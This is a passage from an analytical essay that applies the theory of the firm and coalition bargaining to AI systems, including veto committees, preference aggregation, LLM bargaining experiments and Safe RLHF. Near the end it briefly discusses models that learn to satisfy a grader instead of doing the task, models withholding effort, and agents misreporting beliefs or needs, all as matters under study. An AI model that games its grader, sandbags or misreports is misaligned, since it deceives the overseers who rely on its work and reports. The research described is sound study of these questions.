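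Researchers have nevertheless returned to the subject. Vinit Desai found in 2016 that when an organization performs poorly, its board becomes more involved, and managers who could otherwise follow their own priorities have to compromise. Henrich Greve and Cyndi Man Zhang studied Chinese companies during the move from state socialism to a market economy. They reported in 2017 that supporters of each system built coalitions that affected which mergers and acquisitions their companies made. In 2019 they reported that coalitions formed among decision makers with similar experience, who could recruit neutral colleagues as allies. These studies are better than counting complaints about politics because they connect particular people to particular decisions. Their evidence of bargaining is weaker, since people with similar experience can reach the same opinion without anyone offering anything. Levinthal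 and Pham's 2024 simulation is part of the same revival.

Some of the most useful recent evidence comes from economists studying other questions. The 2025 study of chief executives with business degrees and the 2026 study of Italian buyouts, both described earlier, show what happens to pay when power in a firm shifts.

### Where the predictions differ

If a tariff affects an industry of many firms, all these theories predict much the same change in prices. They differ when only a company's fixed costs rise. A profit maximizer keeps its price, output and staff the same, because the same plan is still the most profitable. Williamson's managers cut their staff and expenses. In Cyert and March's firm, anyone who was receiving more than it took to keep them may lose something, including workers with generous pay and customers with easy credit.

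Danish managers without business degrees raised wages when foreign demand made their firms more productive. Aoki's theory predicts this, but a theory in which only managers enjoy the slack does not. Aoki's model can also explain why wages changed after a different kind of executive took over, because the balance of bargaining power may have changed.

One can distinguish Aoki's efficient bargain from Cyert and March's coalition by checking whether the members' agreement is consistent. Efficient bargainers would not leave a plan unused if it made everybody better off, and their agreement would not depend on who spoke first. Cyert and March expected coalitions to leave such plans unused, to be swayed by who spoke first, and to keep old promises after the reasons for them had gone. Evidence that a company's history affects what it does would not be enough to tell the two theories apart, because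 models in which people depend on trust also predict this.

A better test would use the factory that interrupts its production runs in the spring to please customers and goes back to long runs in the autumn to save on overtime. A researcher could work out from its schedules how much extra the managers paid to avoid each late delivery in each season. Efficient bargainers would pay about the same to avoid a late delivery in both seasons unless wages, customers or the balance of power had changed. If none of these had changed, and the managers paid 500 in April but refused to pay 100 in October, they were probably responding to whoever had complained last, as Cyert and March predicted.

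## Whether a coalition can have one consistent set of preferences

Managers who pay 500 to avoid a late delivery in April but refuse to pay 100 to avoid one in October are wasting money. By accepting one more late delivery in April and one fewer in October, they could save 400 for the coalition's members to share. If the members kept removing waste like this, they would end up valuing punctuality at the same rate all year, and the firm would behave more like one person with a utility function. AI safety researchers have argued about whether any group of agents must end up this way. They care because an AI system may consist of several subagents, but their arguments apply to firms too.

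### Committees with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that has a pizza and will swap it for another only if nobody objects. One member wants pepperoni, whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms, whether or not there is pepperoni. The first member vetoes swapping a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the second vetoes the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever it has.

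This committee has incomplete preferences. It does not find the two pizzas equally good, because if it did, it would swap one for the other in return for a penny, and neither member would give up a favorite topping for that. But nobody can exploit this indecision to make the committee pay for nothing. Each swap must leave no member worse off, so no series of swaps can leave a member worse off than at the start. Majority voting gives less protection. The three people who had 12 to divide could overturn every agreement, and a group that pays a little for each change can end up back at its first agreement with less money.

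Wentworth also showed that if a chooser faces a finite list of options and its preferences never run in a circle, they match the preferences of some committee with vetoes. He concluded that such a committee is often a better model than a single utility function. His main example is a market, where each trader can refuse a trade that would make him worse off. The traders therefore never agree to a pure transfer of wealth from one to another, and the trades they do accept depend on who is rich at the time.

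Vetoes protect members from losses but can block gains. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, managers ran their company like this committee, and with eight goals they almost never found a change they could accept.

### Contracts that complete the preferences

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argued that a committee with vetoes usually does waste something, and that its members have a reason to stop. They illustrated this with their own supposed tastes in pizza. The table shows how much each man likes each topping.

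| Name | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers John and David a different pizza in exchange for theirs, and they accept only if both prefer it. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy because it would lower his utility from 2 to 1. David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni because it would lower his from 3 to 2. But making both swaps would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

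No utility function fits the two men's choices. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, so a function might give both toppings the same number. They won't swap anchovy and pepperoni either, so it might give those two the same number. But then mushroom and pepperoni would also have the same number, although both men prefer pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the men sign a contract beforehand in which each gives up one veto. Suppose that over 100 evenings, John's veto would leave them with mushroom instead of anchovy on 20, and David's would leave them with anchovy instead of pepperoni on another 40. If both give up their vetoes, John gains 2 on each of 40 evenings and loses 1 on each of 20, so he is 60 better off. David gains 2 on each of 20 evenings and loses 1 on each of 40, so he breaks even and has no reason to sign.

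They can solve this with a lottery, tossing a coin when they sign to decide whether David's promise takes effect. On average they then swap anchovy for pepperoni on 20 evenings instead of 40. They have anchovy as often as before, and 20 mushroom evenings have in effect become pepperoni evenings. Each man is 20 better off on average.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever a coalition prefers one option to another and cannot rank some third option against either. If no three options are related in this way, the options fall into groups that the members can put in order, and a utility function can represent that order. So if members keep signing contracts until no further contract would help them, they end up acting as a single utility maximizer.

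### What the contracts require

The men must be able to hold each other to the contract. Once they have an anchovy pizza, David would rather keep it, even if he promised otherwise. Firms have the same difficulty with policy commitments. Only the prospect of losing the workers' trust kept the managers from breaking their promise about the old plant. A lottery makes enforcement even harder, since a head of production would have to give up a project because of a number drawn years earlier.

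John and David must also agree about which offers to expect. Suppose John thinks pepperoni would be on offer on only 10 of the anchovy evenings, while David still expects 40. Let q be the chance that John's promise takes effect and p the chance that David's does. John expects to gain 20p − 20q, so he will sign only if p is larger than q, but David expects to gain 40q − 40p, so he will sign only if q is larger than p, and no contract of this kind suits both. Such disagreements are common in firms, and the Carnegie experiment with costs and sales suggests that people's jobs are enough to produce them.

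Finally, John and David have to agree on one of many possible contracts. With the original numbers, if John's promise always takes effect, both gain from any p between one-quarter and 1, but John wants a high p and David wants a low one. If each holds out for better terms, they may sign nothing. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* pointed to a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. It shows that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee a sale every time both would gain, unless an outsider subsidizes it. Aoki's efficient bargain leaves out this problem. Department heads who slant their forecasts to win a larger budget are in much the same position as the buyer and the seller.

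In some decisions, the losing side cannot be compensated later. Another commenter imagined John and David dying on a desert island and a rescue boat with room for one. Neither will agree that only the other should live, and no later concession could make up for dying. Few business decisions are that final, but a company that closes its only research laboratory may never get the staff back, so the researchers have little reason to accept the closure in return for a promise of getting their way on a later decision.

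### Is short sight to blame?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down, so the argument threatened his proposal. He replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that John and David miss out on a gain because they consider one swap at a time and refuse any that makes either of them worse off right away, not because they can't rank the pizzas.

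Thornley would have them compare whole sequences of swaps. Under his Caprice Rule, a chooser rules out a sequence if another available one ends at least as well on every member's scale and better on at least one, then picks any sequence that remains. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that somebody will offer them anchovy and then pepperoni. They both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they rule out keeping the mushroom and take the anchovy. They may then keep it or swap it for pepperoni. Either way, they don't end up with mushroom, and they still haven't ranked anchovy against pepperoni.

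The reply works better for one person with divided aims than for two people. If John and David trade the mushroom for the anchovy and stop there, John ends up with a value of 1 when he could have kept 2. Before he gives up the mushroom, he will want David to promise to accept the pepperoni, so they again need a contract. The members of a firm are in John's position because they are separate people with separate careers.

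Wentworth answered that choosers seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley thinks they can treat the swap as a gamble. If there is an even chance of a pepperoni offer, and they would accept it, then taking the anchovy means an even chance of ending up with anchovy or pepperoni. Whether or not they can rank this gamble against mushroom, they need not knowingly choose something worse. If they never imagined the pepperoni offer, they won't realize they missed it, so they have no reason to change their preferences. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might do better by completing a short-sighted agent's preferences, provided the designer expects some kinds of offer more than others. Founders writing a company's charter are in a similar position.

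*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turned this reply into a set of theorems. Suppose a company's directors can't decide whether selling an old plant for 100 is better or worse than keeping it, and they turn down the offer. Later somebody offers 90. They can't rank that against keeping the plant either, so they accept, and get 10 less than they could have had. Under Petersen's rule, an agent compares whole plans and never settles for one that is worse than a plan it passed up earlier, so the directors would refuse the 90. Petersen proved that an agent that follows the rule never chooses a plan when a better one was available, even under uncertainty, and that its preferences need not be complete.

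The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had already objected to a rule of this kind that Thornley proposed. His objection implies that the directors have no reason to refuse 90, because the offer of 100 has gone and 90 is no worse than anything they can still get. Real directors might well refuse it anyway. The managers Cyert and March describe treat past decisions as settled, and one who watched the board turn down 100 would find it awkward to propose 90.

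After turning down 100, the directors behave as if they prefer the plant to 90. If every decision added a preference like this, they might eventually have a complete ranking. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and proved that it has limits. It doesn't happen unless new options appear, and even then some choices always stay open. For example, someone might rank jobs in the same city by salary but be unable to compare jobs in different cities. If she has offers in three cities, she will always be free to choose among at least three jobs, the best in each city.

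Wentworth objected that an agent that has picked a plan behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete, so Petersen's rule only makes the agent complete its preferences at the start instead of later. Petersen answers that the agent could just as well have picked another plan. Petersen is right on the original question, because his agent has incomplete preferences and wastes nothing. But Wentworth's point matters for predicting what the agent will do. Somebody who watches a company carry out one plan can't tell whether its directors ranked that plan above the others or chose it arbitrarily.

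### Harsanyi's weighted sum

If a coalition did have one utility function, it would have to be of a particular kind. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered groups that choose between gambles. He assumed that every member ranks gambles by expected utility, the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, and that the group does the same on a scale of its own. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility from an option x must then be

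U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

apart from a constant, where uᵢ is member i's utility and wᵢ a fixed weight.

Suppose one plan gives the first of two members 10 and the second nothing, another does the reverse, and a compromise gives each 5. Each member is indifferent between the compromise and a fair coin toss between the two extreme plans, so the group must be too. If the group maximizes expected utility, it values the coin toss at the average of the two extreme plans. It must value the compromise the same, so it can't add value to the compromise for being balanced.

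As a result, the company whose floors led it to plan Z might have done better by tossing a coin between X and Y. Z offered a profit of 10 and a market share of 23 percent, compared with 12 and 20 percent for X and 9 and 26 percent for Y. Suppose the finance director cares only about average profit and the head of sales only about average market share. The coin toss has an expected profit of 10.5 and an expected share of 23 percent, so the finance director would be better off than with Z and the head of sales equally well off.

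So a coalition that settles on Z gives up half a unit of profit on average, by its own members' standards. Companies have a good reason for rarely deciding strategy by coin toss, though. Whoever lost the toss would soon want to reopen the decision, while nobody loses everything under Z.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, because the scale of each member's numbers is partly arbitrary. If we double all the finance director's numbers and halve her weight, the group's choices stay the same. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) restates the theorem and adds conditions under which the weights are equal. In a firm, bargaining would have to determine the weights.

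The theorem also assumes that the group ranks all options, which Wentworth and Thornley dispute. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) drops that assumption and gives each member and the group a set of utility functions instead of one. The group prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on every function in the group's set. Each of those functions is then a weighted sum that uses one function from each member's set. So a group can respect everything its members agree on and still leave many options unranked.

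No real firm satisfies these conditions exactly, but coming close may be enough. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a decision maker nearly respects unanimous preferences, a weighted sum approximately describes its choices. This result still requires the firm to maximize expected utility, which the managers with the factory schedule do not do.

### Members who expect different things

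Fixed weights fail when members disagree about facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what two people with different beliefs should want from a machine they build together.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second arrangement, which is a bet on the color the robot will see.

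A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If Alice's share of the weight is more than two-thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its color. If her share is less than one-third, it gives Bob the whole cake, and in between it cuts the cake in half.

Critch proved that an arrangement neither party can improve on without hurting the other must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also change the parties' weights as the machine learns, multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party had given to each new observation. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and an event occurs that one had given a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The weights are now 4 to 1, and a second event with the same probabilities makes them 16 to 1. If the parties always assign the same probabilities, the ratio of their weights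 never changes, and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

In a firm that worked like this, executives whose forecasts came true would gain influence over goals as well as over forecasts. If the head of sales correctly predicted a boom, the company would give more weight to her goals. The executives would all have agreed to this beforehand, because each expected to be right. Levinthal and Pham's divisions similarly gain votes, but from their results instead of their predictions.

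The agreement is hardest to keep when it requires the executives who predicted badly to give up power. The dominant coalitions described earlier often respond to such a threat by rewriting the rules. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs, and he warns that they may misreport what they believe and want, or exaggerate how well they could do elsewhere. He adds that his condition is too weak on its own, because a machine that serves only one party also meets it. In Barnard and Simon's terms, the other party would not participate.

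### When every member gains

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) asked when joining a group benefits all of its members. With neural networks in mind, they represented each member by the probabilities it gives to a list of outcomes. They measured how much a member likes an outcome by the logarithm of that probability, so members favor the outcomes they find likely. They chose the logarithm because language models are rewarded on that scale for predicting text during training.

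In this model, the group's probability for each outcome is the product of the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of the member's weight, rescaled so that the group's probabilities add up to 1. This amounts to applying Harsanyi's weighted sum to the logarithms of the probabilities. A member gains if it is better off on average when the outcome follows the group's probabilities than when the outcome follows its own.

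The table gives an invented example with two equally weighted members, A and B. The last row shows each member's average score, which is the same for both.

| Outcome | A alone | B alone | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current product | 95% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| Build a new plant | 4% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Enter a new market | 1% | 4% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Score for each member | −0.224 | −0.224 | −0.207 | −0.244 |

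When the group multiplies, both members gain, because each gives up some of a minor wish and the outcome they both favor becomes more likely. With a simple average, they make the same kind of sacrifice but the shared favorite is no more likely, so both lose. Lee and colleagues proved that averaging can never make any member better off without making another worse off. In effect, averaging picks one member at random to decide, and the others may dislike the result.

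They also proved that two members with different probabilities can't both gain if there are only two outcomes. The group's probability for each outcome lies between theirs, so each member's favorite becomes less likely if they favor opposite outcomes, and the keener member's does if they favor the same one. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain in some groups. But some sets of members can't form such a group whatever weights they are given, and even when a member gains, some of its own parts may lose. For example, a sales department may be right to accept a deal that eliminates its export team's jobs.

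These results fit March's view that members with overlapping wishes strengthen a coalition without anyone having to offer them something extra for their support. But the results apply to firms only loosely, because people can expect something without wanting it, as when a finance director thinks a recession is likely.

### Bargaining over how to decide

Richard Ngo thinks that a weighted sum is the wrong goal for a coalition. In his version of the cake problem, Alice and Bob each value every extra slice as much as the last. If they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives all the cake to whoever has more weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cake, so the smallest bribe could lead it to give everything to one of them. They also can't make the merged agent value a fair division for its own sake. They could toss a coin for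 control, but the loser would want to back out.

One reply is that if Alice really values each slice equally, she should be as happy with an even chance of the whole cake as with half of it. She might do better if the merged agent gave the cake to whichever of them was cheaper to bake for, as long as she thought she was equally likely to be that person. Ngo answers that this would encourage both to lie about the cost of baking, and that whoever learned that no more cake was coming would leave. The reply is correct for parties who can make binding commitments and check each other's claims, so the disagreement is mostly about how often real parties can do this.

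Ngo proposes that subagents bargain over a procedure for making decisions. Ideally, each subagent would do best by following the procedure honestly, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. They might give each subagent control over one kind of decision, vote, pick a decider at random, or let one choose whom to delegate to. A procedure also works in situations nobody foresaw, whereas a bargain over outcomes would have to cover every situation that might come up. But Ngo accepts that a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own.

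A firm already looks much like this. Its departments control different kinds of decisions, its board votes and its chief executive delegates. In the firm Cyert and March describe, budgets and the division of jobs let members settle terms without listing every future choice, and the firm has no goal of its own either. But firms are not good at getting people to be honest. Glaser and his colleagues, for example, found padded budget requests at the conglomerate they studied.

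In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo (2024) includes companies and countries among his examples and asks what could make agreements between subagents binding without a court to enforce them. He suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments should expect its future selves to break the ones it makes now, so it benefits at every stage from keeping them. The managers with the old plant kept their promise for a similar reason. This incentive is weaker in a company whose chief executive leaves after four years, because the person who broke the promise will be gone when the workers stop believing promises.

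Nobody yet has a satisfactory mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) calls for one that treats the firm and its employees as the same kind of object, so that it can describe conflicts between them, such as a corporation trying to make its employees more loyal. Harsanyi's and Critch's formulas leave out such conflicts, because once the members have agreed on the weights, the group has no interests that differ from theirs.

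Wentworth and Lorell end by asking economists who think that most markets can't be described by a single set of preferences, "then why ain't you rich yet?" If a group's indecision wastes something, an outsider could arrange the missing contracts and keep part of the gain. Inside a firm, the executive, March's political broker, is in the best position to do this. Executives already spend much of their time on such bargains, yet firms go on switching between long and short production runs for years. The most likely explanation is that many of the missing agreements would cost more to negotiate and enforce than they would save. If so, the amounts that managers pay to avoid a late delivery in April and in October should move closer together when promises between sales and production become easier to check, for instance when both departments start using the same cost figures.

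## AI systems made of competing or negotiating parts

An AI system might settle on one consistent set of preferences more easily than a firm does, because its designers can write promises between its parts into the program, while sales and production departments often can't check each other's promises. Whether it does depends on what the parts are. Cyert and March's theory fits a team of AI agents well when the agents act for people who want different things. It is a poor fit for a single neural network with tendencies that pull its answers in different directions. When developers train one model to meet several requirements at once, the theory describes the people who set the requirements better than it describes the model.

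### Agents that act for different people

Suppose a manufacturer and a supplier each use an AI agent to negotiate a delivery contract. The companies are the members of the coalition, and the agents represent them. Each side can bargain with prices, delivery dates, information and the threat to walk away, so the theory applies almost unchanged. It fits less well when one person has several agents write, test and review a program. Those agents may disagree, but they all serve the same person, so they are more like the Milwaukee officials who disagreed about what a playground was for than like division heads competing for money.

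In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one language model play three representatives and told each to get as much as possible for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only plan that would go to a vote, and all three voted. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
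|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Proposer's favorite | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The plan needed all three votes. The proposer offered its favorite, but the requesting group's representative voted no, so every group got the fallback. The proposer could have had 57 by offering the other compromise.

Ali ran 60 such games with the language model Qwen3-Next-80B. Half the plans in each game would have made every group better off, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered such a plan in about 30 of the games. The model did so in 6, and in 31 when Ali showed it how many groups would gain from each plan. The voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, and the group that stood to lose vetoed all the rest. The missed agreements came from the proposer, which did not allow for the others' votes. Allowing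 for those votes is the main skill of March's political broker.

The voting rule mattered too. In an earlier set of games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 plans passed under majority voting, all at one group's expense. Only two passed when the vote had to be unanimous, but both helped everyone.

These games test single decisions. No published experiment seems to have given language-model agents different interests and then tested whether their joint choices were consistent. The payoffs in the table suggest that if the representatives voted by majority on two plans at a time, the proposer's favorite would beat the requested plan, which would beat the other compromise, which would beat the fallback. This ranking is consistent but bad for the requesting group. Under unanimity, the representatives would all prefer the requested plan to the fallback but could not rank the proposer's favorite against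 either. Wentworth and Lorell expect a contract to help in cases like this. With other payoffs, majority voting could produce a cycle in which one plan beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

Studies of groups of models have mostly measured things other than bargaining. The collective rationality category of the benchmark in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) scores how well models cooperate and how accurate their joint answers are. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared six models' judgments of moral dilemmas alone and after discussion in groups of two or three. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to help others, all six judged the harm more acceptable in a group. A group's decisions may therefore differ from what its members' separate answers would suggest, even without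 bargaining.

The members may also choose inconsistently. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) estimated how much better one coalition had to be before an agent reliably chose it. The threshold was about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3 on the study's scale of value, and agents chose almost at random when the difference was smaller. Both models are old, but any agent with such a threshold could accept a series of slightly worse deals without its principal noticing.

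Another program could act as the broker. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, simulated agents who each wanted a different version of a document. An AI mediator repeatedly picked two groups and proposed a text between their positions, giving more weight to the larger group. Members who preferred the proposal to the status quo could move to it, and the process stopped when a majority supported one text. The mediator knew exactly what every agent wanted, but few executives know this about the people in their firms.

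### Tendencies inside one network

A single model may tend both to help its user and to refuse dangerous requests, and some requests trigger both tendencies. If we call these tendencies members of a coalition, it is hard to say what they could bargain with. They own nothing, have no outside offers and cannot withhold their work, so Barnard and Simon's participation condition does not apply to them.

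The mathematics of coalitions can still describe the result. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that when the scores are sums of contributions from different parts of the network, the model is multiplying the parts' probabilities, as in their formula for a group. They also apply the formula to the "Waluigi effect", in which encouraging a model to play a benevolent character makes a hostile opposite easier to bring out. In their analysis, bringing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces misbehavior more than only strengthening the benevolent one. A designer can do this without the parts' agreement, which members of a coalition would never give.

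Researchers have mostly studied a question that does not require identifying the parts, which is whether a model's choices look like those of one chooser. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility function with some randomness. If outcome x has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², the model should choose it over y with probability

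P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the choices of larger AI models better. Random choices would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models the rate was below 1 percent. When asked open-ended questions, these models also named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

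In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster show that when a model answers with a single unit of text, its scores and the randomness in its sampling form an exact random utility model. A utility function therefore always fits the model's answer to any one prompt, so a good fit may be weak evidence that the model has consistent preferences. Stronger evidence would be a ranking that stays the same when the question changes.

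In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with the same 30 unrelated statements. A consistent chooser should pick the outcome at least as often each time it improves. On average, only 59.5 percent of the models' choice curves met this standard, even though the models could usually tell which version was better. When they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time.

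The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere makes a curve fail, and most curves moved in broadly the right direction. But the results weaken the claim that consistency grows with scale. The medium-sized GPT-5.4 model was more consistent than the small or large one, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large models passed 25, 54 and 41 percent of the time. Reasoning raised those rates to 58, 74 and 59 percent.

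Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that each choice had a consequence. When the tasks were answering questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. For professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 after the researchers excluded models that strongly favored whichever option was in a particular position, and it could easily have been due to chance. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest available. More capable models are probably more consistent in general, but the pattern is not dependable enough to assume that it holds for a particular model.

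### Several rankings in one model

A model's choices may fit a mixture of several rankings even when they don't fit any single one. Suppose a model answers from one of three rankings at random: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but the model will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found such circles in seven models' choices that one ranking with random errors could not explain. A mixture of rankings often predicted choices it had not seen better than one ranking did. They call such a model a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest it reflects the many authors and raters whose judgments went into its training.

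Having several rankings is a good reason to expect conflict within a model, but it does not mean the model contains several agents. Four of the seven models also gave answers about which American city had more people that a single ranking could not explain. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes treated Denver as the third largest of the 50 cities it compared and sometimes as the 41st. Such confusion about Denver's population does not mean the model contains a faction that favors Denver. The number of rankings also varied by subject. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes.

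A utility function can still be useful within one kind of decision. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to diagnose a patient, rule out the disease or defer, and estimated how much weight each gave to missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferrals. These weights matched 61 to 82 percent of a model's decisions, or 85 to 100 percent when the prompt stated the probability of disease. The weights that models reported matched only 24 to 60 percent. A model's past decisions on similar cases are therefore a better guide to what it will do than its stated priorities.

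A model's own choices are also distinct from its guesses about other people's. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models' numerical judgments of people's preferences over flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce those judgments. An agent that relies on such guesses to buy things for a customer could be inconsistent even if the customer is not.

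### Several requirements for one model

When developers train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the bargaining takes place among people outside the model, including the developer's safety and sales staff, customers and regulators. These people can offer or withhold work, money and permission, and coalition theory can explain which requirements they agree on. Simon's account of goals as constraints can describe how the model is supposed to treat those requirements, which are not themselves parties to the bargaining.

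Developers can combine requirements into one score or keep them separate. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a survey of systems with several agents and goals, gives the example of a commuter choosing between a taxi that costs 20 and takes 10 minutes and a train that costs 5 and takes 30. If we know what a minute is worth to her, we can combine time and money into one total for each option and compare them. Otherwise, it is better to work out the reasonable options and let her choose.

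A limit on the average is also different from a limit on every trip. If the commuter takes the taxi and the train on alternate days, her journey averages 20 minutes, which meets an average limit of 25 minutes. But if no journey may take longer than 25 minutes, she has to take the taxi every day. Similarly, a model that keeps its average harm below a limit may still give some very harmful answers.

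Safe RLHF, a training method that Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, uses an average limit. One program scores answers for helpfulness and another for harm. Training maximizes

H − λ(D − d),

where H is average helpfulness, D is average harm and d is the limit. The method raises λ, the penalty for harm, while D is above d and lowers it when D is below. Once harm settles at the limit, the model is maximizing a weighted sum, with λ as the rate of exchange between helpfulness and harm. The developers chose the limit, and training found the rate. If users begin asking more dangerous questions, further training will change the rate to keep the limit, whereas a fixed rate would let harm rise.

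In 2025 Mohamad Chehade and colleagues introduced satisficing alignment, which applies thresholds while a finished model is writing its answer. The method maximizes one main objective, such as helpfulness, and requires the others only to reach set levels. This is closer to maximizing profit while keeping market share above a floor than to satisficing in Simon's sense. Because the system maximizes a single objective, it is easier to predict than Cyert and March's firm, as long as the thresholds and scoring programs stay the same.

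OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) sets constraints that are not numerical. The Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are normally the best guide to what people want. But OpenAI also sets firm boundaries and requires human oversight, and users cannot trade these away for a more helpful answer.

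The boundaries work like Simon's constraints, while the values leave much to the model's judgment. As with "serve the customer", people can agree on care and human agency more easily than on what a model should do when the two conflict. The Spec does not specify how to weigh them against each other, so an outsider can predict what a model should refuse more confidently than how it should balance values within the boundaries. But the Spec describes only the behavior OpenAI intends, and training determines how closely the model follows it.

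### How AI systems differ from firms

Unlike a worker, an AI agent usually cannot quit, so its designer can impose one objective without bargaining for its consent. This removes an important source of lasting conflict. The exception is an agent acting for someone who can withdraw. For example, if a supplier's agent reports that the terms are bad, the supplier will leave. To predict how a system of such agents will behave, we need to know what each person they represent would get elsewhere.

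Workers can also stay in a job and do less. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested something similar by giving a model the same task while varying whether success would bring about an outcome it had ranked high or low. Wang and colleagues report that the study found no reliable effect on performance. There is therefore little evidence so far that models withhold effort as underpaid library assistants do.

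Copies of a model can share goals much more closely than two managers can, which pushes a team of copies toward one objective. But Ali's three representatives were the same model, and they still voted against one another because their instructions differed. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten copies makes the team easier to predict but is much weaker evidence that it is right than agreement among ten independent experts.

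Designers can enforce some agreements in code. A program could release a payment when another agent delivers a file, or carry out the lottery that John and David agreed to. Members can then give up a veto without trusting one another, which moves the group toward one consistent set of preferences. But a program can enforce only what it can check, and it can check that a report arrived on time more easily than that its author looked hard for bad news. Conflict is therefore likely to persist over the parts of a job that are hardest to measure, and agents may still exaggerate what they need.

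Developers can also change the members of the system. Caja Los Andes, the Bolivian lender, chose graduates whose goals it could shape, but a developer can retrain a model or replace it overnight. This pushes the system toward whatever the developer wants, though the developer is itself a firm whose goals may change when its own coalition renegotiates. A system may then behave consistently within each version but change its priorities between versions, so records of an old version's choices may be a poor guide to the new one.

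### Training all the parts for the same reward

A firm's departments receive separate budgets, but training usually adjusts every part of a neural network to raise one score. This is probably the strongest push toward a single objective, and it resembles team theory, in which all members share one payoff. It does not guarantee consistency, since the models with circular preferences were also trained this way, and the resulting objective may not be the one the developers intended.

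In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model may learn either to do the task well or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their grader.

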